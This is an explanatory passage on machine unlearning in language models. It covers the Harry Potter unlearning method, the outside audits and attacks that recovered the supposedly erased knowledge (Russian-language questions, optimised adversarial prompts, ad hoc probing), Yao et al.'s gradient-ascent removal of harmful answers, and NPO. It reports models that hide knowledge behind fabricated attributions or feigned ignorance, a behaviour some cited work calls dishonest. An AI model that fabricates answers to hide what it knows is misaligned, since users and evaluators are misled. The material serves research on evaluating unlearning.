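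The other sentence begins "Harry Potter's two best friends are", and Llama gives nearly all the probability to "Ron" and "Hermione". Gradient ascent on "Ron" starts slowly, as it did on "lamb" in the nursery rhyme, and when the probability of "Ron" falls, "Hermione" becomes the most likely next word. The substitute in the rhyme, "dog", was harmless, but "Hermione" comes from the same books as "Ron".

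In both cases, gradient ascent lacks a target. Eldan and Russinovich therefore ask, for every token in the books, what a model never trained on the books would have predicted at that point. They call this the generic prediction. They approximate it in two ways and combine the results, because anyone who had a model retrained without the books, which would supply the prediction directly, would have no need to unlearn.

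### Subtracting what the books add

Making a model forget the books is hard, but making it remember them better is easy. Eldan and Russinovich trained Llama further on the novels to get what they call the reinforced model. Given only "His best friends were", with no mention of Harry, it continues with Ron and Hermione. Tokens whose logits rise between the original model and the reinforced one are probably tokens that depend on the books, so the researchers push those logits down:

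generic logit = baseline logit − α × max(0, reinforced logit − baseline logit)

The baseline is the original Llama model, and α sets how hard to push. They used α = 5. Here is the calculation for "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw", with invented logits:

| Next token | Baseline | Reinforced | Rise | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ron" | 9.0 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| "Hermione" | 8.5 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
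| "his" | 7.0 | 6.6 | none | 7.0 |
| "a" | 6.5 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| "snow" | 2.0 | 0.4 | none | 2.0 |

The highest generic logit belongs to "his", so "his" becomes the training label at this position. It would do in any school story.

The formula ignores tokens whose logits fell. Eldan and Russinovich say only that this version seemed to work better and that the information is in the increases, but the last row suggests a reason. Without the max, "snow" would have the highest score, 2.0 + 5 × 1.6 = 10.0, only because the reinforced model gave it an even lower logit than the original did.

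Eldan and Russinovich found two kinds of sentence where subtraction fails. Sometimes the reinforced model recalls the plot more exactly and reverses the ranking of two characters. If the logit for "Ron" goes from 9.0 to 8.9 while the logit for "Hermione" goes from 8.8 to 9.6, the generic logits are 9.0 and 4.8, and "Ron" ends up further ahead than before. More often, a prompt full of characters' names already makes the model almost certain of the next word, so further training on the books leaves almost nothing to subtract.

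### Swapping the names

The second approximation removes the names that prime the model. Eldan and Russinovich gave random passages to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked it to list expressions specific to the books, called anchored terms. For each one, GPT-4 also supplied a generic translation, a replacement that would fit the sentence but belong to no particular series. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball", "Harry" became "Jon" and "Ron" became "Tom". They ended up with about 1,500 pairs.

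The researchers wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic, or Harry Potter and Hogwarts, which requires training the model to continue the original names with something else. Making the model treat the word "Harry" as if it were "Jon" would have been simpler, but a user could then type the substitute names, translate the output back, and recover the whole story.

For each block of 512 tokens, the procedure is:

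1. Replace the anchored terms, run the original model on the translated block and record its logits at every position.
2. Run the reinforced model on the untranslated block.
3. Apply the formula, using the logits from the translated block as the baseline, and take the highest-scoring token at each position as the label.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the untranslated block with these labels.

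Taking the baseline from the translation also helps with sentences whose next word the original model already predicted with high confidence. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a logit of 15.0 after "Harry Potter's two best friends are" and the reinforced model gives it 15.1. If the baseline comes from the same text, subtraction only lowers "Ron" to 14.5, still far above the other candidates. When the sentence is about Jon instead, the original model might give "Ron" only 4.0 and "Sarah" 6.0. The reinforced model's 15.1 is 11.1 above that baseline for "Ron", so subtraction lowers "Ron" to −51.5. If the reinforced model gives "Sarah" no more than 6.0, "Sarah" becomes the label.

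In one block printed by Eldan and Russinovich, Hermione clutches at Ron, and the label for "Ron" is "her". A little later, the label for "Harry" is "Jack", and where the characters point their wands into every nook, the label for "wands" is "gaze". The input keeps all the original names before each of these words, so training steers the model away from the books in contexts that would otherwise lead it towards them.

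Swapping names creates its own inconsistency. If the text reads "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the translation has Jon in both places, so the label for the last word is "Jon". But the input still begins with Harry. The model would learn that a boy called Harry introduces himself as Jon, and early versions did produce muddled text of this kind. To fix this, Eldan and Russinovich exclude an anchored term from the loss from its second appearance in a block onward. They also lower the logits of translations whose originals have already appeared, so "Jon" is an unlikely label anywhere after "Harry".

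A LessWrong forum post, *Who is Harry Potter?*, raised a different problem with the translations, as a prediction made before looking at any evidence. A school of spells that sorts its pupils into lion, eagle, badger and snake houses is still recognisably Hogwarts. The original model would continue such a text in the same manner, so the supposedly generic predictions would keep the plot and style of the novels. The post suggests checking whether the unlearned model still prefers stories with four houses to stories with three or five. The worry is fair, since GPT-4 itself translated "Slytherin" as "Serpent House", but it matters less for copyright, where a sufficiently different imitation may be lawful.

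### What the tests measured

The forget set consisted of the novels (2.1 million tokens) and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries about them. Eldan and Russinovich made three passes over this text to train the reinforced model and two for the unlearning.

To measure forgetting, the researchers wrote 300 prompts with GPT-4's help, each based on a random passage from the books. In a typical prompt, Harry returns to class and sees his best friends. GPT-4 then graded the completions. A name or detail unique to the books counted five times as much as an unprompted turn towards wizards and fantasy, and apparent lucky guesses scored zero. GPT-4 was an inaccurate grader, so the researchers also inspected the final model's completions by hand. They don't explain how they scaled the total, so the resulting familiarity score is easier to interpret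 as a ratio than as an absolute amount. They calculated a second score from 30 prompts without grading completions. They sorted the likely next tokens into specific and generic ones by hand, then averaged the total probability the model gave to the specific ones.

| | Original | 20 steps | 80 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity (probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
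| ARC-challenge (hard science questions) | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.416 | 0.414 |
| ARC-easy (easier science questions) | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.724 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sentence's ending) | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.560 | 0.557 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.762 | 0.760 |
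| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.665 | 0.657 |

Most of the familiarity disappeared in the first 20 steps. The scores Eldan and Russinovich present for their finished model are those of the 80-step version, which lost about one percentage point on average across the seven benchmarks and 2.4 points on the worst of them. Long runs of gradient ascent damage a model far more. However, none of the benchmarks covers subjects close to the books, such as other fantasy novels or British folklore.

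The replacement is visible in the next-token probabilities. After "Harry Potter studies", the original model gave "magic" 22 per cent and "the" 9 per cent. By step 120, "magic" was at zero and "the" at 57 per cent. The Hermione problem, in which one Harry Potter name replaces another, appeared only briefly. When Harry climbs the headmaster's tower to speak to "Professor", the original model gave 72 per cent to the first token of "Dumbledore" and the rest to the first token of "McGonagall". After 20 steps the leading token was "S", presumably for Snape, at 25 per cent. After 40 steps "S" had dropped to 5 per cent, and no continuation was above 7 per cent. Gradient ascent alone might well have left Snape as the leading prediction.

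Neither half of the method worked as well alone. With the reinforced model and no name swapping, the familiarity score never dropped by more than what the researchers call a factor of 0.3, and unlearning still failed on simple prompts about Harry's best friends. Name swapping without the subtraction could match the full method's familiarity score, but scores on the seven benchmarks then fell by an average of about three percentage points instead of one.

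Meta had spent 184,000 GPU-hours pretraining the model. Eldan and Russinovich say in one place that unlearning took about one GPU-hour, and in another that it took 30 minutes on four GPUs, which is two GPU-hours. It is unclear whether either figure includes the reinforced model, whose three passes would more than double the work. Even ten GPU-hours would be less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for pretraining.

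"Who's Harry Potter?" also applied its method to Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model trained only on synthetic text, after first adding the Potter material to its training data. The original Phi-1.5 had trained on little or none of the books' text, so it was close to a model retrained without them, and its answers could have shown how a model responds when it doesn't know the books. The paper doesn't make this comparison and reports only that the results resembled those for Llama.

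### Leaks and outside tests

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. When they asked for famous fictional schools, the unlearned model listed Hogwarts first, but attributed the school to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. It also still gave "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult for people with non-magical parents. They thought a reader of Wikipedia would know such facts, and suspected that these survived because the forget set did not cover merchandise, the theme park and other material outside the novels.

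Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that their non-adversarial prompts might miss knowledge that a determined attacker could extract. They compared checking an unlearned model to jailbreaking, the search for prompts that get round a model's safety training, so they published the model and invited people to try to recover the erased knowledge. They also thought Harry Potter might be unusually easy to unlearn, because its invented vocabulary makes it easy to identify exactly what the method should target. Textbooks and other non-fiction have fewer distinctive terms and contain ideas that a list of names would not capture.

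The paper's abstract made the bolder claim that the method could "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". Microsoft's model card describes an equally broad aim, to erase almost all knowledge of the series, including what the model had learned from sources such as Wikipedia. Yet the paper's stated goal was to imitate retraining without the books, and a model retrained that way could still identify Harry Potter, because it would have trained on many reviews, news stories and encyclopaedia articles about the books. Eldan and Russinovich call the loss of Wikipedia-level knowledge an unwanted side effect that further training could repair, although they had put encyclopaedia-style entries in the forget set. Whether a leaked fact counts as a failure depends on which goal the method is judged against.

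The first outside audit came the same month. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) looked for texts on which unlearning had changed the model little, by comparing the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assigned to each text's least probable tokens. This comparison flagged 103 of 1,000 questions and 188 passages from the first four books. Sampling 20 answers to each flagged question produced some correct ones, including answers about Harry's owl Hedwig, Hagrid's spider Aragog and the spell that summons objects. The unlearned model also continued each flagged passage from its first 200 words, and GPT-4 rated 5.3 per cent of the continuations at least four out of five for similarity to the original. Even a model that had never trained on the books would sometimes guess what happens next from 200 words of the real story, and the audit does not measure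 how often.

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, took up the invitation with much simpler tools. In March 2024 he reported the results of ten prompts he had typed into a converted copy of the model on his own computer. Two of the answers named Harry Potter, although neither prompt did. Asked what a muggle is, and told not to make anything up, the model answered that the word comes from "the Harry Potter book series by Terry Pratchett" and means a person without magic. Asked about "he who shall not be named", it mentioned a powerful villain in a Harry Potter series by Michael Scott. Shostack counted two more answers as near misses, one of which gave the villain's name as Voldemar Grunther.

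Most of the other prompts recovered nothing. A request for a story about a boy who lived under the stairs produced an ordinary boy called Timmy. Shostack writes in his blog post *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM* that the model did "pretty well" on his first few attempts. The test is too small to give a leak rate. He also did not run the same prompts on the original model, had no fixed rule for what counted as a near miss, and left the software on its default settings, so the same question could give different answers. The muggle question produced a near miss on one attempt and Harry Potter on the next. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that the ability is gone, and Shostack found two within ten prompts. In a later trial outside the count, he asked why a man named Harry Potter might find his name a burden. The model replied that he shared it with the hero of J.K.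 Rowling's series, "The Boy Who Lived".

### Questions in Russian

Eldan and Russinovich used English for both the training text and the prompts. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, asked the unlearned model in Russian who Harry Potter was. It answered in Russian that he was a fictional character from the novels of the English writer Joanne Rowling. It also placed Dumbledore in the series and described Snape as a teacher at a school of magic. When asked the same question in English, the model had answered "a British actor, writer, and director".

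The three Russian answers only demonstrate the effect, and the one study that tried to measure it points the other way. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) translated completion prompts into Spanish and Russian, and the unlearned model still scored lower on familiarity than the original. They took this as a sign that the unlearning carried over to other languages, though they could conclude little because the original model also did badly in both. Schwarzschild and colleagues nevertheless cite them as having made the same observation. The two results may be compatible. A direct question that names Harry Potter gives the model much more help than an unfinished sentence, so the model could answer the question and still fail to complete the sentence.

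Schwarzschild and colleagues also compared the probabilities of true and false answers to questions about the books. Unlearning had made the true answers less likely, but the model still gave them clearly higher probabilities than the false ones. It therefore still held information that separated right answers from wrong ones, even though it called Harry an actor when answering in English.

Their main test searches for the shortest prompt, often a meaningless string of tokens, that makes the model produce a given text exactly. They divide the length of the text by the length of that prompt. A ratio above one means that the model produced more tokens than the prompt contained, so it must have stored some of them. If an optimised prompt of 8 tokens yields a 20-token line of Dumbledore's, the ratio is 2.5. In trials on other models, they never achieved a ratio above one for random strings or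 for news stories published after training, which suggests that the search cannot just put the answer in the prompt. With adversarial prompts they elicited 57 per cent of the Harry Potter responses from the original Llama and 50 per cent from the unlearned one. Nearly as much of the text had a ratio above one after unlearning as before.

This is strong evidence against erasure in the broad sense of Microsoft's model card. It is weaker evidence that the model differs from a retrained one, since famous lines from the books appear all over the web, and a model trained without the novels might have memorised them too. The Russian answers also count against erasure, but they are consistent with what a retrained model would produce. A retrained model would be unlikely to give the English answer about the actor.

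Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity score favoured this method, because a model scores highly only by writing words peculiar to Harry Potter, and the method trains it to avoid those words. Even so, they measured a 77 per cent fall in the released model's score, compared with the 98 per cent that Eldan and Russinovich had reported, and the released model did nearly as well as the original on trivia questions. Their several other recovery tests are covered with the later evidence on whether unlearned information is gone or hidden.

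### Whether a false answer counts as forgetting

The unlearned model rarely responds that it lacks information. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Frontier of Data Erasure*, asked it twice about *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* and got two different authors, neither of them Rowling, and two different plots, one about a thief and the other about a young detective. Its answer to one question attributed the whole series to Michael Morpurgo, a real children's author, and its answer to another was that the series didn't exist. It also answered correctly that Ron and Hermione were Gryffindor students. Qu and colleagues argue that if the model can't give a summary, it should reply that the information is not accessible.

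Eldan and Russinovich had answered this objection in advance. They considered the inventions ordinary behaviour for Llama, because Llama-2-7B also makes up answers when asked about people or books that don't exist. If so, a model that had truly forgotten Harry Potter would confidently make things up about him, and training it to say "I don't know" would be an improvement unrelated to whether it had forgotten.

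Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*. They rebuilt the name-swapping method for real people with Wikipedia pages. To make a model forget where the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born, they replace his name with another person's, record what the original model predicts for that person, and train the new model to predict the same for Wattenbach. They also change the substitute's name back to Wattenbach's in the output, which solves the "my name is Jon" problem more cleanly than leaving tokens out of the loss.

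A single substitute name gives the model a definite false answer. Averaging the predictions for 20 substitutes avoids this. Suppose that for each substitute the model gives a probability of 60 per cent to a different town and 5 per cent to a phrase such as "I don't know". With one substitute, the town is the most likely answer. In the average of 20, each town has only 3 per cent, so "I don't know", still at 5 per cent, becomes the most likely answer. In the experiments, the version with 20 names answered more than 90 per cent of questions about the forgotten people by indicating that the information was unavailable.

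But on a benchmark of invented authors, the single-name version came closer than averaging to a model retrained without them. The retrained model concentrated its probability on particular answers, while averaging spread it out. So researchers have to choose between matching a retrained model and getting a model that admits ignorance. Liu and colleagues prefer a model that admits ignorance, and they list fabrication as a failure of unlearning.

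Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, go further and classify invented substitutes as dishonest, naming the Harry Potter method as an example, because a plausible falsehood leaves a user worse off than an open admission of ignorance. This is persuasive as a standard for a product, since a person who asks a company to erase their address would hardly be content if the chatbot gave out someone else's, or credited them with a career they never had. But an admission of ignorance need not mean that the information is gone from the weights. Gu and colleagues tested one method that trains models to say "I don't know", and found that the model often refused open questions but still answered multiple-choice ones correctly.

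A model can even be made to profess ignorance without any training. Thaker et al. (2024), in *I'm Not Familiar with the Name Harry Potter*, found that simple instructions in the prompt could produce results comparable to fine-tuning. In an example from *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Llama responds to a sentence about Hagrid's love of dangerous creatures by describing itself blinking nervously and saying it has never heard of him. This is plainly suppression, since the model's weights are unchanged, but a test that only measures professed ignorance would pass it.

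Neither a false answer nor an admission of ignorance therefore shows whether the model has forgotten. The content of the false answers is more informative. In the October 2023 audit, the model correctly described "Alohomora" as a spell for unlocking doors, but attributed it to a "Magic for Good" series by John G. Hartness. It also correctly described a dragon guarding the vaults at Gringotts Bank, but placed the bank in the "Harry Roper" series by T.L. Knighton. Both series are invented, but the facts are Rowling's. Eldan and Russinovich had set out to break the link between Harry Potter and his world. In answers like these they succeeded, but the model still output facts about that world and attributed them to other books.

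## Unlearning behaviour from examples of what the model should not say

Eldan and Russinovich knew which text they wanted to remove, and they built a replacement for it token by token. In the same month, October 2023, three researchers working at ByteDance addressed the case where a developer has a collection of a model's abusive or dangerous answers but no examples of what the model should have said. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) proposed gradient ascent on the bad answers, with two extra terms to limit the damage. They presented this as a way to align a model with human values that needs few resources.

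The standard way to stop a model from saying what it should not was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People write good answers for the model to imitate, a second model learns to score answers the way people would, and developers then train the language model to get high scores. Bad answers are easier to collect than good ones, which someone has to write. Users report bad answers, and developers can largely automate red teaming, the practice of provoking a model into misbehaving.

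Yao and colleagues argue that a developer with little money should first stop the harmful answers, even if the model then produces nonsense in their place. A user who gets one appalling answer may stop trusting the model, even after many good ones. This priority makes sense for questions that nobody should answer, but less so when someone asks about an overdose, because a blank reply could also harm them.

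### A forget set from outside the training data

The forget set here is a list of prompts, each paired with a bad answer. The model need not have trained on these pairs or written the bad answers itself. The pairs are examples of a general concept such as harmfulness, so unlearning also has to work on harmful questions that are not on the list.

This rules out the retrained model as a standard. If the model never trained on the forget set, retraining without that set reproduces the original model, including its harmful answers. Yao and colleagues therefore aim for a model whose answers to the listed prompts differ as much as possible from the bad answers, while its answers to all other prompts stay close to those of the original model.

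A training objective that only rewards distance from a bad answer doesn't favour any particular good one. If the bad answer is an insult, a polite refusal, a soup recipe and a blank line all meet the objective. Yao and colleagues accept that, without examples of good answers, the best they can expect is unrelated or nonsensical text.

### The three-part update

Each training step combines three gradients:

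new weights = old weights − ε₁ × gradient of L(forget) − ε₂ × gradient of L(random) − ε₃ × gradient of L(normal)

The constants ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ set how much each part counts.

L(forget) is the ordinary loss on the bad answers with its sign reversed, so minimizing it means doing gradient ascent on that loss. Yao and colleagues compute it only on the answer tokens, which worked much better than including the prompt.

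L(random), the random mismatch term, is the ordinary loss on answers unrelated to the prompt. The program pairs each harmful prompt with responses from a set of normal questions and trains the model to give those instead. In the nursery rhyme example, one step of ascent lowered the probability of "lamb" only from 0.900 to 0.884. If the developer also trains on "the" as the random answer, with equal weight, the logit of "lamb" falls by 1.00 instead of 0.10, "dog" stays where it was, and "the" rises by 1.00. The new probabilities are 0.711 for "lamb", 0.172 for "dog" and 0.117 for "the". Most of the change comes from the random answer, because ascent has little effect while the model is still confident.

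Yao and colleagues make a similar argument with gradients. If g is the gradient of the loss on the bad answer, one step of ascent raises that loss by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of g, which is tiny when g is small. Also training the model on a random answer whose gradient points the opposite way makes the increase larger. With a g of length 0.01 and an opposing gradient of length 1, the increase is about 100 times larger. But a random answer's gradient doesn't always point the opposite way, and one that resembles g works against the ascent. Yao and colleagues only hope that some random answers will help.

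They also expected the random term to help preserve the model's fluency. A model can stop giving a bad answer because it has lost the ability to write coherent text, and training on grammatical sentences should make this less likely.

L(normal) keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to the original model's. It is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position in a normal answer, the program takes the log of the ratio of the original model's probability to the new model's for each token, then averages these logs, weighted by the original probabilities. If the original model gave "Paris" 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and the new one gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary training on normal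 answers did not preserve performance well, and that this penalty worked better.

The normal examples should also have the same format as the forget set. If the harmful examples are questions and the normal ones are passages from novels, the model can learn to respond badly to anything that looks like a question. Yao and colleagues therefore paired questions with questions and book text with book text.

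### Harmful questions

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B and on OPT-1.3B and OPT-2.7B, which belong to the family of open models that Jang and colleagues had used for comparison. The harmful questions and answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The normal questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Most runs lasted 1,000 batches of one or two examples each.

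A moderation model judged whether the answers to 200 prompts from the forget set and 200 unseen prompts were harmful. Diversity is the share of unique tokens in an answer. Utility is a reward model's score for answers to normal questions, where higher is better. The paper refers to the version with ascent and the KL penalty as plain gradient ascent.

| Model | Version | Harmful, forget set (%) | Harmful, unseen (%) | Diversity, unseen | Utility |
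|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | original | 47 | 53 | 0.80 | −3.60 |
| OPT-1.3B | ascent + KL | 1 | 3 | 0.10 | −3.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | all three parts | 6 | 7 | 0.82 | −2.98 |
| OPT-2.7B | original | 52.5 | 52.5 | 0.81 | −3.61 |
| OPT-2.7B | ascent + KL | 1.5 | 4 | 0.27 | −3.28 |
| OPT-2.7B | all three parts | 3 | 4 | 0.22 | −2.96 |
| Llama-2-7B | original | 54 | 51.5 | 0.36 | −3.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | ascent + KL | 2 | 1 | 0.96 | −4.25 |
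| Llama-2-7B | all three parts | 1 | 3 | 0.17 | −3.44 |

After unlearning, the models gave almost no harmful answers, even to questions they had not seen during unlearning. When the models were instead only trained further on books, in the hope that they would forget on their own, the smallest model still gave harmful answers to 34.5 per cent of unseen questions and Llama to 52.5 per cent.

But most of the successful answers were whitespace or nonsense. In four of the six unlearned versions, more than 80 per cent of the generated text was one character repeated, so Yao and colleagues did not report a fluency score. A high diversity score doesn't guarantee that the text makes sense either, since a string of random characters with no repeats would score 1. At least one readable answer was still harmful. When asked which country has the dumbest population, an unlearned model replied "Poland"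 and then started a new question.

A program that answered every harmful prompt with a blank line would score 0 per cent on this test. Yao and colleagues take the result on unseen questions as evidence that the models had forgotten the concept of harmful behaviour. The models could equally have learned to recognise harmful questions and reply with whitespace, which would be suppression rather than forgetting.

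The utility scores held up fairly well, and in all three models they were better with the random term than without it. But Yao and colleagues also changed other settings between the two versions, so the improvement may not be due to the random term alone. With the random term, they used a learning rate ten times lower for OPT-1.3B and gave the ascent 40 times more weight for Llama. The normal test questions also came from TruthfulQA, the dataset they used for the KL penalty, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on other tasks.

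Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, repeated the harmfulness experiment with GPT-4 as the judge and found a greater loss of utility. Gradient ascent was usually the best of the existing methods at reducing harmful answers and the worst at preserving utility. They proposed training a copy of the model to be more harmful, then subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model. On Llama-2-7B, this gave a harmful rate similar to that of the two ascent methods, with perplexity about 50 times lower. They were promoting their own method, but their result is consistent with the collapse that other researchers saw with gradient ascent.

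### A Harry Potter novel and wrong answers

In their copyright experiment, Yao and colleagues trained each model on a purchased e-book of the first Harry Potter novel to ensure it had seen the text. They then made the models unlearn part of the book, using other books as the normal data. To test for leaks, they gave each model 200 characters from the novel, generated the next 200 by greedy decoding and compared them with the real text. They counted a continuation as a leak if its overlap with the original exceeded a low threshold.

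| Model | Leaks before: forget set / unseen (%) | Leaks after: forget set / unseen (%) | Diversity before and after | Utility before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 15 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0.83, 0.007 | −4.91, −4.88 |
| OPT-2.7B | 74 / 70 | 0 / 0 | 0.82, 0.007 | −5.51, −5.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | 81 / 81 | 1 / 1 | 0.67, 0.007 | −4.66, −4.83 |

These figures are for the full three-part method. Leaving out the random term gave almost the same leak rates, the same diversity and slightly better utility. A single token repeated about 140 times would have a diversity of 0.007, and Yao and colleagues confirm that most continuations were one character repeated over and over.

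The leak rate is a crude measure. When the researchers trained OPT-1.3B further on other books, which contained no Harry Potter text, its leak rate on the forget set rose from 15 to 78 per cent. They attribute the rise to the model writing longer passages about Harry Potter, all of them invented. If invented passages can count as leaks, the original rates may overstate how much of the novel the models had memorised. The rates after unlearning are more reliable, because the output is then a row of identical characters, which contains none of the novel's text.

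The models also stopped reciting the unseen passages, which came from parts of the same novel that they had trained on but not unlearned. A copyright holder would welcome this, but it also fits the suspicion that the models had learned to recognise the book's style and stop producing text.

Yao and colleagues make a similar point about their third experiment, on false answers. Unlearning wrong answers to deliberately misleading questions lowered the rate of wrong answers to unseen questions from 45.5–60 per cent to 8.5–12.5 per cent. Unlearning a wrong answer to one question can't teach a model the facts behind another, but as they explain, the model only has to learn which kind of question to answer and which to leave alone. Diversity was again close to zero in most cases, so the models had mostly stopped answering.

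Nonsense answers are also poor evidence that a model has lost the information. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) recovered much of the supposedly forgotten private data from models that answered direct questions with gibberish.

### Better than RLHF at 2 per cent of the time?

The abstract's boldest claim is that unlearning achieved better alignment performance than RLHF with 2 per cent of its computing time. The evidence is one comparison on OPT-1.3B, with mostly default settings for RLHF. Both methods ran on a single A100, a data-centre chip, and the saving in time seems real. Unlearning took about as long as light fine-tuning, while RLHF required three stages.

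"Better" here means a lower harmful rate. After full RLHF, 4 per cent of answers to the forget prompts and 7.5 per cent of answers to unseen prompts were harmful, compared with 1 and 3 per cent after ascent with the KL penalty. With 200 prompts in each set, that is 8 harmful answers against 2, and 15 against 6, which is few enough for chance to matter. The unlearned model did better than RLHF by hardly saying anything. Its diversity on the unseen prompts was 0.10, against 0.88 for the RLHF model, and its utility score on normal questions was also lower.

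The three-part version is the fairer comparison with RLHF because it produced varied text. Its rates of harmful output were 6 and 7 per cent, about the same as RLHF's, and its utility was slightly higher. Yao and colleagues more accurately call the performance "comparable" in their slides for the 2024 conference version.

Yao and colleagues make a stronger case with a variant that trains the model to reply "I can't assist it" to harmful prompts instead of giving random answers. The harmful rates were 1 and 3 per cent, the diversity was 0.82 on unseen prompts, and the utility of −3.26 almost matched RLHF's −3.21. A developer would probably want this behaviour, but the training uses a good answer, even if only one sentence long, so it departs from the original setting of having only bad examples. Fine-tuning on the refusal without any gradient ascent might have done as well, but they did not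 report that test. They also mention that a developer could detect nonsensical output and replace it with a stock refusal. The model would then be working as a filter for harmful questions.

The paper was still influential. In the 2024 version, Yao and colleagues note that many later researchers used their method as a baseline. They also write that theirs was the first unlearning method for large language models, but Jang and colleagues had published one a year before them.

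### Harmful answers at a loss of 60

Before adding the two extra terms, Yao and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone on OPT-1.3B. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had climbed to 60, but the model still produced them. When asked, it still insulted someone's hair. It stopped giving harmful answers only after about 1,000 batches, and by then it replied with whitespace. It had also begun to fail on normal questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed the word "Answer" repeatedly.

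The meaning of a loss of 60 depends on how it was calculated. The paper's formula adds up the losses on all the tokens in an answer, so a 30-token answer with a loss of 60 would have an average loss of 2 per token, which is not unusual. But the paper describes the figure as abnormally high, which suggests it is an average per token. If so, the model gave each token a probability of about 10⁻²⁶.

Even when the loss on the forget set is extremely high, the model can still give harmful answers, because the loss measures only the exact answers in that set. Suppose a model has 1,000 different insults for the same question and gives each a probability of 0.0005, so that it insults the user half the time. Gradient ascent on one insult can raise its loss arbitrarily high, and the other 999 will still come up about half the time. Yao and colleagues concluded that a developer should continue gradient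 ascent for three to five times as many batches after the loss has risen sharply. That stopped the harmful answers, but it also took the model well into the range where gradient ascent destroys it.

Zhao and colleagues also found loss to be a poor guide to forgetting when they trained small networks to read handwritten digits and then used four methods to unlearn one digit, such as 7. A network retrained without that digit had a loss of about 4.4 on it, which corresponds to a probability of around 1.2 per cent for the correct answer. The unlearned networks had average losses between 4.37 and 4.40 and never identified the digit correctly. Although the four methods gave nearly the same loss and accuracy, the typical difference between their logits and those of the retrained network ranged from 0.009 to 0.509.

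Their mathematics shows where such differences come from. Take a linear model, one forgotten example, and a method that trains on the retain set while raising the loss on that example. The unlearned model's prediction for the example then differs from the retrained model's by

e × s / (1 − s)

Here e is the retrained model's error on the example, and s grows with the weight on the ascent and with how distinctive the example is compared with the retain set. The gap is about a ninth of e at s = 0.1, equal to e at 0.5, and nine times e at 0.9, and it grows without limit as s approaches 1. In this setting, ascent always overshoots the retrained model unless the retrained model already predicts the example perfectly.

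The theory has so far been less useful for large language models. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a Llama model with about a billion weights, using TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Scores calculated before unlearning partly predicted which retained examples would change most, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49. But the scores were not clearly better than simpler measures, such as the example's loss in the original model, and they could not predict how large the changes would be.

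### Putting a brake on the ascent

Six months after Yao and colleagues' work, *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) addressed the collapse by changing the gradient ascent itself. Ascent keeps lowering the probability of an answer after the model has stopped giving it. These late updates do much of the damage because, as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* shows, the less likely the target token already is, the more severely another update squeezes the remaining probability into the single most likely token. This may well be how models end up repeating one character.

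Zhang and colleagues started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative to RLHF. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely, both relative to the original model. In unlearning there is only a rejected answer, so they dropped the other half. For a bad answer with probability p₀ in the original model and p in the current one, the loss of negative preference optimisation (NPO) is

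NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Its gradient is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The constant β controls how soon the brake takes effect. These are the values for β = 0.1, the default in the software that Zhao and colleagues used:

| p/p₀ | Weight | NPO loss | Change in the gradient ascent objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 13.86 | 0 |
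| 10⁻¹ | 0.89 | 11.69 | −2.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 5.50 | −11.5 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.18 | 1.91 | −23.0 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.02 | 0.20 | −46.1 |

At the start, NPO is identical to gradient ascent. By the time the answer's probability has fallen by a factor of 10¹⁰, the push to lower it further is less than a fifth as strong. Because this is the probability of the whole answer, a 50-token answer reaches that point when each token's probability has fallen by 37 per cent. The NPO loss can never go below zero, whereas the gradient ascent objective can keep falling without limit. As β approaches zero, this weakening disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent again.

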